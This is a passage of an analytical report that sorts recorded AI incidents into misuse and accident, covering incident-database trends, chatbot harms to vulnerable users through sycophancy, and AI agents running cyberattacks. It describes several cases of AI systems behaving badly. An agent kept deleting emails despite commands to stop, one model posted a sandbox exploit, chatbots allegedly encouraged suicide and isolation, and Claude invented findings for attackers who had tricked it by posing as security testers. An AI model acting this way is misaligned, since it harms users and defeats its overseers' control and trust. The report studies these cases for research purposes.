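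The rise since 2022 is too large for small revisions to explain, and the OECD's monitor also shows an increase. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI. *The Watchtower Imperative* interprets the rising totals as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make it safe. That may be true, but the totals can't establish it without figures on how much AI is used. Atherton told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny.

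### Who causes the harm, and whether they intend it

The mix of causes has changed along with the totals. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents coded as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share with a human as the main cause. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew, while the share involving lack of capability or robustness shrank. Around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images.

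An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* coded 51 per cent of all incidents in the database as intentional. It put 35 per cent of all incidents under "malicious actors", but 57 per cent of those reported in 2025 up to that point. Of the 426 incidents in that category, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

Malfunctions could have become more common even as their share of incidents shrank, if fraud grew faster. If malicious actors caused 57 per cent of the 362 incidents in 2025, about 156 had other causes, which is more than the total number of incidents in either 2020 or 2021.

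The trend in human causes also partly reflects changes in which products exist. A deepfake generator makes what its user requests and then stops, so a database with many deepfakes will contain many incidents that people caused intentionally. The MIT AI Risk Repository advises readers to treat such patterns as indicative and check them by other means.

### A check from other news sources

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) offer one such check in *RiskNet*. They filtered hundreds of millions of news items and grouped 264,776 reports of specific events into 54,386 incidents. About two-thirds of those reports came from a licensed collection of negative Chinese news about AI, and most of the rest came from English-language news. AIID and AIAAIC supplied only about 2 per cent, so the dataset is nearly independent of them.

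Its most common subdomains are:

| Type of risk | Share |
|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 19.78% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18.16% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11.75% |
| False or misleading information | 11.08% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 9.09% |
| Loss of privacy | 5.92% |

Malfunction and misuse are both prominent in RiskNet, as they are in AIID, but in different proportions. Malfunction is the largest single type, followed closely by a category that combines cyberattacks and weapons, with fraud well behind. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds cyberattacks in few of AIID's recent incidents. The prominence of deepfake fraud in AIID therefore depends partly on where its contributors and editors look. MIT's subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals is not among RiskNet's six most common, so its share must be below 5.92 per cent. That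 limit is loose, but it is consistent with the very low total in AIID.

Zhang and colleagues also coded each incident by entity and intent, but these codes are too unreliable to settle whether people or machines cause more of the harm. The model they used for the full dataset matched expert-checked labels 80 per cent of the time for entity and 78 per cent for intent. It did worse on the types of risk, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so small differences between the shares in the table mean little.

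The number of incidents is uncertain too. In a test with 351 known incidents, the grouping method produced 476 because it split some events into several incidents. An earlier, looser method joined more than 260,000 reports into a single incident.

### What AIID added in 2026

The editorial groups in AIID's roundups give more detail on recent incidents. The table compares Atherton's batch for February to April with his batch for May to July and combines similar groups. The last column gives the category that seems to fit most titles in each group.

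| Group | February–April | May–July | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | 22 | 27 | Misuse |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 | Misuse |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 19 | Accident |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 | Accident |
| Sexual images and abuse | 11 | 12 | Misuse |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | Mixed |
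| Chatbots and personal harm | 9 | 11 | Disputed |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | Mixed |
| Policing and public institutions | 7 | 8 | Mixed |
| Pricing, employment, gambling and profiling | 3 | 5 | Mixed |
| Total | 109 | 148 | |

The three groups that are mostly misuse make up 45 per cent of the first batch and 43 per cent of the second, not far from MIT's figure for intentional incidents. The comparison is rough because the groups are mixed. The political group, for instance, includes an accident in which Grok reportedly mistook a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu for a deepfake.

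As Atherton warns, these numbers do not measure how often harms occur. For example, the number of physical incidents more than doubled between the batches, but at least 6 of the 18 in the second batch happened before 2026. The second batch also has seven records for Waymo and three for Zoox, but without the miles each company drove, these counts cannot show which robotaxi company is safest or test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that Waymo has benefited from its caution.

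### Three cases under the four questions

For most of these incidents, the four questions from the previous section have straightforward answers.

In July 2025, a deepfake of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly helped criminals take nearly a million dollars from an elderly person in Ontario through a cryptocurrency scam. The software presumably made the convincing video the criminals wanted and did nothing else. As in many such cases, it is unclear whether the developer had forbidden such videos. According to Booth, more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, because reports name the platform that carried the scam and not the tool that made the video. The case is still plainly misuse, since people intended the theft. The platform might have stopped it by checking its adverts, or a bank by delaying the payment. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences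 of this kind, which are outside the AI system.

A malfunction from June 2026 is just as easy to classify. A driverless Zoox vehicle reportedly entered a fire scene hidden by smoke. Its operator wanted it to drive safely, which includes staying out of fire scenes even if nobody had written a rule about smoke. Nothing in the report suggests that the vehicle had any goal other than following its route, so this was an accident. The incident prompted a recall to address the detection of heavy smoke. If Zoox vehicles now avoid such scenes, the tool view's prediction about ordinary safeguards will have held in this case.

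Institutions cause a third kind of harm, which people often call misuse although it rarely fits the definition. A facial-recognition error reportedly led police to arrest a Tennessee woman over a fraud in North Dakota, and she spent months in jail. The police wanted a suspect's name, the program returned the wrong one, and people chose to act on it. It isn't clear whether any rule barred them from relying on the match, but checking where she was at the time of the fraud might have cleared her. Nobody seems to have wanted an innocent woman in jail, so this was an accident of poor deployment, however serious the negligence. It would have been misuse if officials had known they were doing wrong, as sheriff's deputies in Cherokee County, Georgia, allegedly did when they used number-plate records for purposes unrelated to police work.

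### How well the tool view fits

The tool view fits these cases well. In each one, someone either intended the harm or could have prevented it by a reasonable choice that left the system useful. The same is true of most incidents in the fraud, sexual abuse, formal records and physical groups, as far as one can tell from their short descriptions. The growing share of human and intentional causes also fits this view, since Narayanan and Kapoor did not predict that misuse would stay rare.

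Its prediction about safeguards fits false citations less well. The AI Incident Database records the 2023 case Mata v. Avianca, in which a lawyer presented court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers can prevent this by looking up every case before filing, and judges have since punished those who didn't. Yet Atherton's May to July roundup includes false citations or similar errors in filings by the prominent law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and by Britain's Crown Prosecution Service. In another incident it lists, a tribunal in India reportedly relied on precedents that an AI had made up.

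Someone who holds the tool view can answer, probably rightly, that checking works and these lawyers didn't do it. But the incidents show that an ordinary safeguard can exist for years without preventing repeats. Lawyers probably also prepare many more filings with AI than they used to, so errors per filing may have fallen. These incidents don't support the mind view, because a chatbot that invents a precedent isn't pursuing an aim of its own.

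The main objection to counting all this in favour of the tool view is that the mind view also predicted ordinary accidents and misuse. The mind view does not imply that a voice-cloning program will refuse to stop or that a facial-recognition system will hide its errors. Such systems have almost no opportunity to behave in these ways, so it is hardly evidence against the mind view that they haven't. Since generators of video, voices and images account for around half of the reported incidents, a large part of the record could not have distinguished the two views.

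The record counts against anyone who expected harm from AI's own goals to be common by 2025. The share of incidents that MIT's classifier attributed to AI fell as systems became more capable. But neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky and Soares expected such harm to be common while systems were weak, and the mind view predicted at most scattered early signs of it.

Judging by their titles, three of the 148 incidents from May to July might be such signs. According to reports, an agent built with the OpenClaw software tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite her commands to stop, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview posted details of a sandbox exploit (a way out of its closed test environment) on public websites. Atherton says several other notable agent incidents from late July came too late for the batch. These few cases can help distinguish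 between the two views more than the hundreds of scams and crashes can, but only if the detailed accounts show whose goals the agents were serving.

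## Classifying chatbot harms to vulnerable users

Harms from chatbots that have flattered, encouraged or misled people in distress are among the hardest in the general databases to classify. The user usually came for help or company, the developer wanted a popular product, and nobody seems to have intended the injury.

Chatbot harms to vulnerable users include suicide and self-harm, delusions, and dependence. Some people killed or injured themselves after long conversations in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged them or failed to discourage them. Others developed delusions, or had existing ones worsen, while the chatbot agreed with them. Dependence is harder to detect, because someone who gradually stops confiding in anyone but a chatbot may have no injury to report.

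Cases in this group are difficult to classify when the user was the victim. Judging by their titles, at least four of the 11 chatbot incidents in Atherton's May to July roundup instead concern people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT about committing or concealing violence, including the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If those accounts are right, the attackers intended the harm and the cases are ordinary misuse.

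### What families allege and what courts have decided

Most of the detail about these cases comes from lawsuits, in which each side chooses what to emphasise. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, which play fictional characters. Garcia alleged that the company had designed the chatbots to draw children into intense relationships without adequate protection. Her lawyers call the case the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in a memo published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

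In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims that alleged a design fault, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. A judge deciding whether claims can proceed assumes the allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the chatbot had caused the death. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CNN report from January 2026 that Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. A jury will therefore probably never weigh Garcia's evidence.

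Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* summarises their allegations, though the centre advised the family's lawyers and is not neutral. The Raines say that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with homework to encouraging suicide, a subject it mentioned six times as often as Adam did. They say it also discouraged him from telling his family. Automated self-harm flags on his account allegedly increased tenfold, but the conversations continued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family's complaint contrasts this with OpenAI's blocking of requests for copyrighted material.

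OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both sides' figures could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still make matters worse in the same conversations. The transcripts are the best evidence of whether the referrals or any harmful replies mattered more. OpenAI (2025) submitted them to the court under seal, and the Raines later chose to keep only a selection sealed.

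In a suit from October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say he had no history of mental illness and used ChatGPT mainly for homework and hobbies until January 2026, when he asked it about Stoic philosophy. They allege that it steered him towards nihilism over the next three months and alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). They also claim that it led him into these conversations unprompted (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). If the transcripts confirm that, Habib did not bring the danger to the conversation, whereas OpenAI argues that Adam Raine did. The transcripts would still have to show whether the chatbot was pursuing a goal or only elaborating on a theme that Habib had raised.

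The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI, and by 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits remain undecided. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability. Five of the eight cases that started the proceeding involve people who died, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the other three, users are suing on their own behalf.

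### How agreement can become dangerous

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user regardless of the truth, can arise from training. After a language model has learned to predict text, raters or users say which of its answers they prefer, and developers train it to give similar answers more often. People often like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that human judges, and the automated judges that developers train to imitate them, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one.

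On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become markedly sycophantic. The following week, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It conceded that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

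The faulty update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain harms that built up over months. The lawsuits mostly concern the ordinary versions of ChatGPT that people used before and after it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

Long conversations can make sycophancy worse because a chatbot composes each reply from the text that came before it. Suppose a man says that his neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot answers that his suspicion is understandable. When he adds more evidence, the chatbot builds on both his suspicion and its own earlier sympathetic reply. After a few hundred messages, the conversation has produced a detailed theory that nothing in it has challenged. If the chatbot has a memory feature, the theory can carry over to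 the next day. The plaintiffs' lawyers in San Francisco allege that ChatGPT's design defects include sycophancy, persistent memory and human-like mannerisms. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation grows. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training might degrade in long ones. A chatbot might therefore recommend a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, then miss the same danger hours later.

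The last part of the mechanism is the user's trust. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35 per cent of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. A chatbot that is available all night and rarely disagrees can be a comfort, but someone who relies on it instead of friends loses touch with the people most likely to notice that something is wrong, and may then rely on it more.

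### Experiments on sycophancy and delusion

Researchers cannot ethically try to make vulnerable people delusional, so they have tested parts of this mechanism separately. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied milder effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the model again, so a company that trains on user approval has an incentive to keep the behaviour.

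*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, used simulated users to test directly how models respond to delusions. The researchers wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user's delusion gradually developed and led towards a harmful request. They ran each conversation with eight models, for a total of 128 runs. The models tended to go along with the delusions, and offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. In 51 runs they offered none. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion or the danger. Because the simulated users followed a script and could not react to the models' replies, the experiment shows how models behave but does not measure what happens to people.

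A 2025 randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with its chatbot Claude. An automated classifier flagged fewer than one in a thousand as conversations that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but even that rate adds up to many conversations on a service with millions of users. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably than others, which creates the same incentive that Cheng and colleagues found.

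### A falling rate and a rising total

These studies do not measure how often chatbots fail people who talk about suicide. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate this for the United States by separating exposure (conversations in which users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm) from harm per conversation. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

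| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | About 4 million | About 12 million | Multiplied by 3 |
| Conversations with a poor response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | Multiplied by 1.7 |
| Poor responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | Multiplied by 0.56 |

The number of poor responses rose by two-thirds even though the chance of one fell by almost half, because there were three times as many of these conversations. The paper gives the change in the rate as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but the fraction is inverted and should be 1.7/3, or about 0.57. The table gives 0.56 because it uses the totals before the increase was rounded to 1.7. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that the rate fell.

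The estimate relies heavily on figures from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to every month of both years and to every company's chatbots. They calculated the number of American users from ChatGPT's worldwide total, its share of web traffic to AI services and the proportion of its users in the United States. They based the quality of responses on OpenAI's comparisons of its own models, assuming that 60 per cent of responses were poor until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October to December.

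The rate of 0.60 for 2024 is therefore assumed, not observed. The whole improvement comes from the last five months of 2025, after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, and depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own product. That assessment used "challenging" conversations, which are presumably harder than average, so both annual totals may be too high. OpenAI also published no figures for models older than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

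Grouping all chatbots together can hide differences between them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to character-based services designed to be agreeable. ChatGPT's improvement is little evidence about the safety of those services. Poor responses are also an imperfect measure of injury, because many users who receive them will come to no harm, while a single bad conversation may contribute to a death.

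Mengesha and colleagues allowed for some of this uncertainty by assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and repeatedly drawing random values from those ranges. In 58.6 per cent of the draws the trend was "mitigating", their term for rising exposure with a falling rate of harm. It was "escalating", with both rising, in 9.8 per cent, and too close to call in the remaining 31.6 per cent. So an improvement is more likely than not, but far from certain.

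Annual totals also don't show changes within 2025. The paper estimates that American chatbots had about 243 million weekly users that December. If 0.15 per cent of them had relevant conversations each week and 8 per cent of responses were poor, about 130,000 conversations would have gone badly that month, compared with an average of 200,000 a month in 2024. On these assumptions, even the total was falling by the end of 2025.

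### Who foresaw these harms

Some people foresaw these harms to vulnerable users, in some cases decades earlier, but the best-known predictions from both the tool and mind views largely missed them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the harms surprised most observers, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom based his argument on a machine that agrees with its user too much.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the mid-1960s. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It had no understanding of what they typed, yet people confided in it, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant the illusion that the program understood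 them, which is milder than psychosis. Still, he had identified the trust on which the later harms depend, in users of a program that plainly had no goals.

Modern warnings were more specific. In 2020 the health-technology firm Nabla tested GPT-3, an early language model, with mock patients, and GPT-3 endorsed suicide when one of them raised the idea. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). One was that people would treat human-like systems as human and so rely on them too much or use them unsafely. They also warned that people's trust in these systems would give the systems, or the companies behind them, new ways to manipulate users.

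Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, came closest to predicting the delusion cases. In an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, he asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, and gave examples of the delusions he expected. He reasoned that a chatbot feels like a person even though the user knows it is not one, and that this contradiction might feed delusional thinking. Later cases and experiments point more to chatbots agreeing with users than to this contradiction.

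In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who worried about AI with goals of its own, described how training on human approval might produce a "sycophant", a system that sought its judges' approval whether or not this served them. She was writing about powerful future systems, not lonely chatbot users, but the fault in the training is the same. A supporter of the mind view can fairly claim her forecast as a partial success.

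Together, these forecasts do not strongly support either view. Weizenbaum, Weidinger and Østergaard all attributed much of the danger to people's tendency to see a mind in the machine, and that tendency can cause harm whether or not the machine has one.

### An accident with an unusual route

On the tool view, these cases are failures of product design, like those of social media, and many lawyers agree. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October, which resemble earlier claims against Meta. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI sought to increase engagement and build dependence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) likewise reports that plaintiffs are applying traditional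 product liability theories to a new technology.

One weakness of the comparison is that a social media feed mostly selects posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot composes a new reply for one user, and nobody at the company chose or saw the words. This difference gives the mind view its best argument, because the user experiences a relationship and the harm comes through what the other party says. If a friend had encouraged a teenager's suicide, people would blame the friend and not the friend's upbringing. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI resists the comparison with a human professional, arguing that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats.

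However, a chatbot can play a social role without having a goal of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares look for behaviour that steers towards an outcome and adapts to obstacles, whereas a sycophantic chatbot mostly goes along with the user. They could reply that it is steering towards approval, but its developers trained it to earn approval, so sycophancy looks like reward hacking.

At least for the April 2025 update, the developers' choices also meet the conditions for counting a human cause as evidence for the tool view. OpenAI made a specific choice when it added the users' ratings, it could have acted on its testers' doubts, and ChatGPT was no less useful after OpenAI withdrew the update. The courts will have to decide whether the same is true of the deaths, because the companies dispute both what they knew and what their chatbots caused.

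The strongest alternative to classifying these cases as accidents is to classify them as misuse. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, which attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" and similar conduct. Misuse in this legal sense means using a product in a way its maker did not permit or foresee. Misuse can also mean intended harm, which might seem to describe a suicidal user who asks a chatbot for help with suicide. But that label would be misleading if the wish to die grew during the conversations, as the Habibs allege. It also fits badly when the company designed its system to guide such users to support and the system failed. Delusion cases are easier to classify, because hardly anyone intends to become delusional.

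Most of these harms are therefore best classed as accidents, with a note that they occur, unusually, through the user's own beliefs and decisions. They don't need a third category. The way they occur matters for prevention because a filter that checks one message at a time may miss a danger that builds up over weeks. A case remains misuse if the evidence supports the claim that the user wanted to hurt somebody else, even if a chatbot also flattered the attacker.

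Evidence from a particular case could change this classification. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and, according to Fortune (2025), that it put continued engagement ahead of his safety. If OpenAI trained it to prolong conversations, the goal was OpenAI's. But if no one did, and transcripts showed the chatbot repeatedly working to isolate users who were trying to leave, investigators would have reason to suspect that it had a goal nobody gave it. One disturbing message would not be enough evidence, because a chatbot imitating a devoted friend might say the same things without any such goal.

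If these cases are treated as accidents, they modestly support the tool view, which predicts that ordinary redesign will reduce harm per use. OpenAI's figures suggest a large reduction within months. But the mind view also predicts that retraining will make bad behaviour in weak systems rarer without eliminating it, and by OpenAI's measure about 8 per cent of responses to the hardest conversations were still poor at the end of 2025.

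## Classifying cyberattacks that AI carries out for human attackers

In the cyberattacks covered here, people plainly wanted the harm, unlike in the chatbot cases, where it is hard to find anyone who wanted the injury. But AI systems did much of the work, sometimes for hours without new instructions. A later section covers break-ins that no person ordered. The three campaigns below range from one in which the attacker used AI mainly for advice to one in which investigators could see almost no human activity.

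### Three campaigns

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Chinese attacker who used Claude for nine months against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The attacker appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. The attacker already had broad technical expertise and ran the operation, while Claude wrote code, analysed findings and gave advice.

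In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a more automated campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on them. Several copies of the agent then surveyed the targets' systems, found weaknesses and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations.

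The operators made the main decisions. They approved the move from surveying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It said it had obtained passwords, but they didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

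JADEPUFFER is the cloud security company Sysdig's name for a ransomware operator, an attacker who locks a victim's data and demands payment to release it. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first documented case of a language model running such an attack from start to finish. The agent entered through an exposed server and moved to a separate production database. There, according to the commands that Sysdig captured, it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. Clark argues that the agent acted autonomously, citing its more than 600 purposeful commands, the running commentary in its code and the speed of its corrections. After a failed login, for example, it produced a working fix in 31 seconds.

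The agent botched the extortion because it never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not recover the settings even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it is also a live account. Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled the account or the model had reproduced the address from its training data. According to a comment in the agent's code, the agent had already copied the victim's data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence that it had.

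### The dispute over "autonomous"

Security researchers quickly challenged Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces defenders use to check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the attack that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun meant that AI companies were using the scare to get rules that suited them.

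The missing indicators are a serious weakness because outsiders had little with which to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic holds the logs and benefits commercially if people think its models are powerful. That doesn't make the account false, and Anthropic did share information with the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for several later cases involving other attackers, and notes that Microsoft had already described one group's method in its own report.

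TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". Anthropic says the operators got Claude to comply by posing as employees of security firms and telling it that it was testing clients' defences. Later accounts from other companies also make Tentler's doubt less persuasive, though they cannot confirm what happened in this campaign.

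The critics have a stronger case about the word "autonomous", partly because of what Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop for *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. According to Lawfare, he said that people had put a great deal of time into building the framework that ran the agents, and called it the "hardest part of this entire system". He also thought that one person using the finished framework could do the work of about ten. These statements are compatible, since a system can take a lot of work to build but little to run.

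Anthropic has also described the same events differently. Its August 2025 report described an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in which Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Klein said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. In November, when Anthropic contrasted this case with GTG-1002, it described the humans in the extortion case as "very much in the loop". Both descriptions may be defensible, but "autonomous" has no fixed meaning here, so a list of the decisions that people kept is more informative than the label.

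JADEPUFFER drew a similar objection from Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel. In his opinion, reported in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), a person still directed the model, and the lost key suggested that this person was unskilled. Sysdig's evidence is consistent with this. Clark had no access to the operator's instructions and did not know where the agent got the password for the production database. If the operator supplied it, a person had probably chosen that target. Later in July, the attacker returned to the same entry server with ransomware designed to destroy AI models. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the operator was investing in better tools between campaigns. Sysdig therefore has good evidence that an agent chose the steps from minute to minute, but very little evidence about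 who started the attack or why.

Even when an agent acts alone, its actions may not cause the damage. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model to find targets and start attacks without human intervention. The confirmed damage came from break-ins the attacker carried out by hand.

### What "80 to 90 per cent" counts

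The best-known figure about GTG-1002 has changed meaning as people have repeated it. Anthropic's full report gives it as a share of "tactical operations". The shorter summary on Anthropic's website gives it as a share of the whole campaign, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) gives it as a share of the "intrusion lifecycle". The table shows how much the share depends on what is counted.

| What is counted | Claude's share in GTG-1002 |
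|---|---|
| Tactical operations | 80 to 90%, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Working time in Anthropic's two timed examples | About 95 to 97% |
| Critical approval decisions | None of the 4 to 6 in each campaign |
| All labour, including building the framework | Unknown, but lower than the share of running time |

The working-time figures assume that Claude's shortest time coincided with the operator's shortest, and its longest with the operator's longest. For instance, if Claude worked for one hour and the operator for two minutes, Claude's share is 60 minutes out of 62, or 97 per cent. The share in the last row could be very different. If a team spent 600 hours building a framework that then ran for 300 hours under 12 hours of supervision, the AI's share would be 96 per cent of the running and supervision time, but only 33 per cent once building time was included.

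Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, all of which make the AI's share of the work look larger. An agent can send several requests in a second, while a human operator may spend ten minutes deciding whether to proceed and then send only one. Splitting a job into smaller tasks also raises the number of operations without changing who is in charge. An operation that produces an invented password may count the same as one that produces a real password, although the invented one only creates work for the person who checks it.

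Such a share can be misleading. In the Vietnamese campaign, the attacker used Claude in 12 of the 14 categories of activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. That is 86 per cent, in the middle of the range for GTG-1002, yet Anthropic describes Claude's role in the Vietnamese campaign as an assistant's.

### Who controlled what

An attack can be classified by who set the goal, who chose the targets, who chose the steps and who could have stopped it. This is a more useful description of how the people and the AI shared control than a percentage.

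| | Vietnamese campaign | GTG-1002 | JADEPUFFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The attacker | The operators | Presumably the operator, though nobody outside has seen the instructions |
| Who chose the targets? | Apparently the attacker | The operators | Unknown for the production server; the agent's code gave reasons for choosing which databases to delete |
| Who chose the steps? | Mostly the attacker, with Claude's advice | Mostly Claude, within a framework that people built | Mostly the agent |
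| Who could have stopped it? | The attacker, Anthropic and the victims' defenders | The operators at each approval, Anthropic and the victims' defenders | Presumably the operator; also the model's unknown supplier and the server's owner |
| What was the result? | Probable access to telecoms, government and agricultural systems | A handful of successful intrusions among about 30 targets | Settings lost for good and a ransom demand that could not restore them |

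The answers about goals hardly change from left to right, but control over the steps passes from the person to the AI. All three cases look like ordinary crimes if only the goals are considered, but the shift in control makes the AI look less and less like a tool.

The last question often has several right answers. Anthropic, for example, banned GTG-1002's accounts once it found them, but it could have blocked the group earlier. Failing to do so does not make Anthropic the attacker, because a misuser is someone who sets the goal. Being able to stop a harm is still a reason to take precautions.

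### The case for misuse

All three campaigns are misuse because people intended the harm. For JADEPUFFER, this is an inference from the ransom note and the operator's return, but a safe one unless the missing instructions turn out to be very strange.

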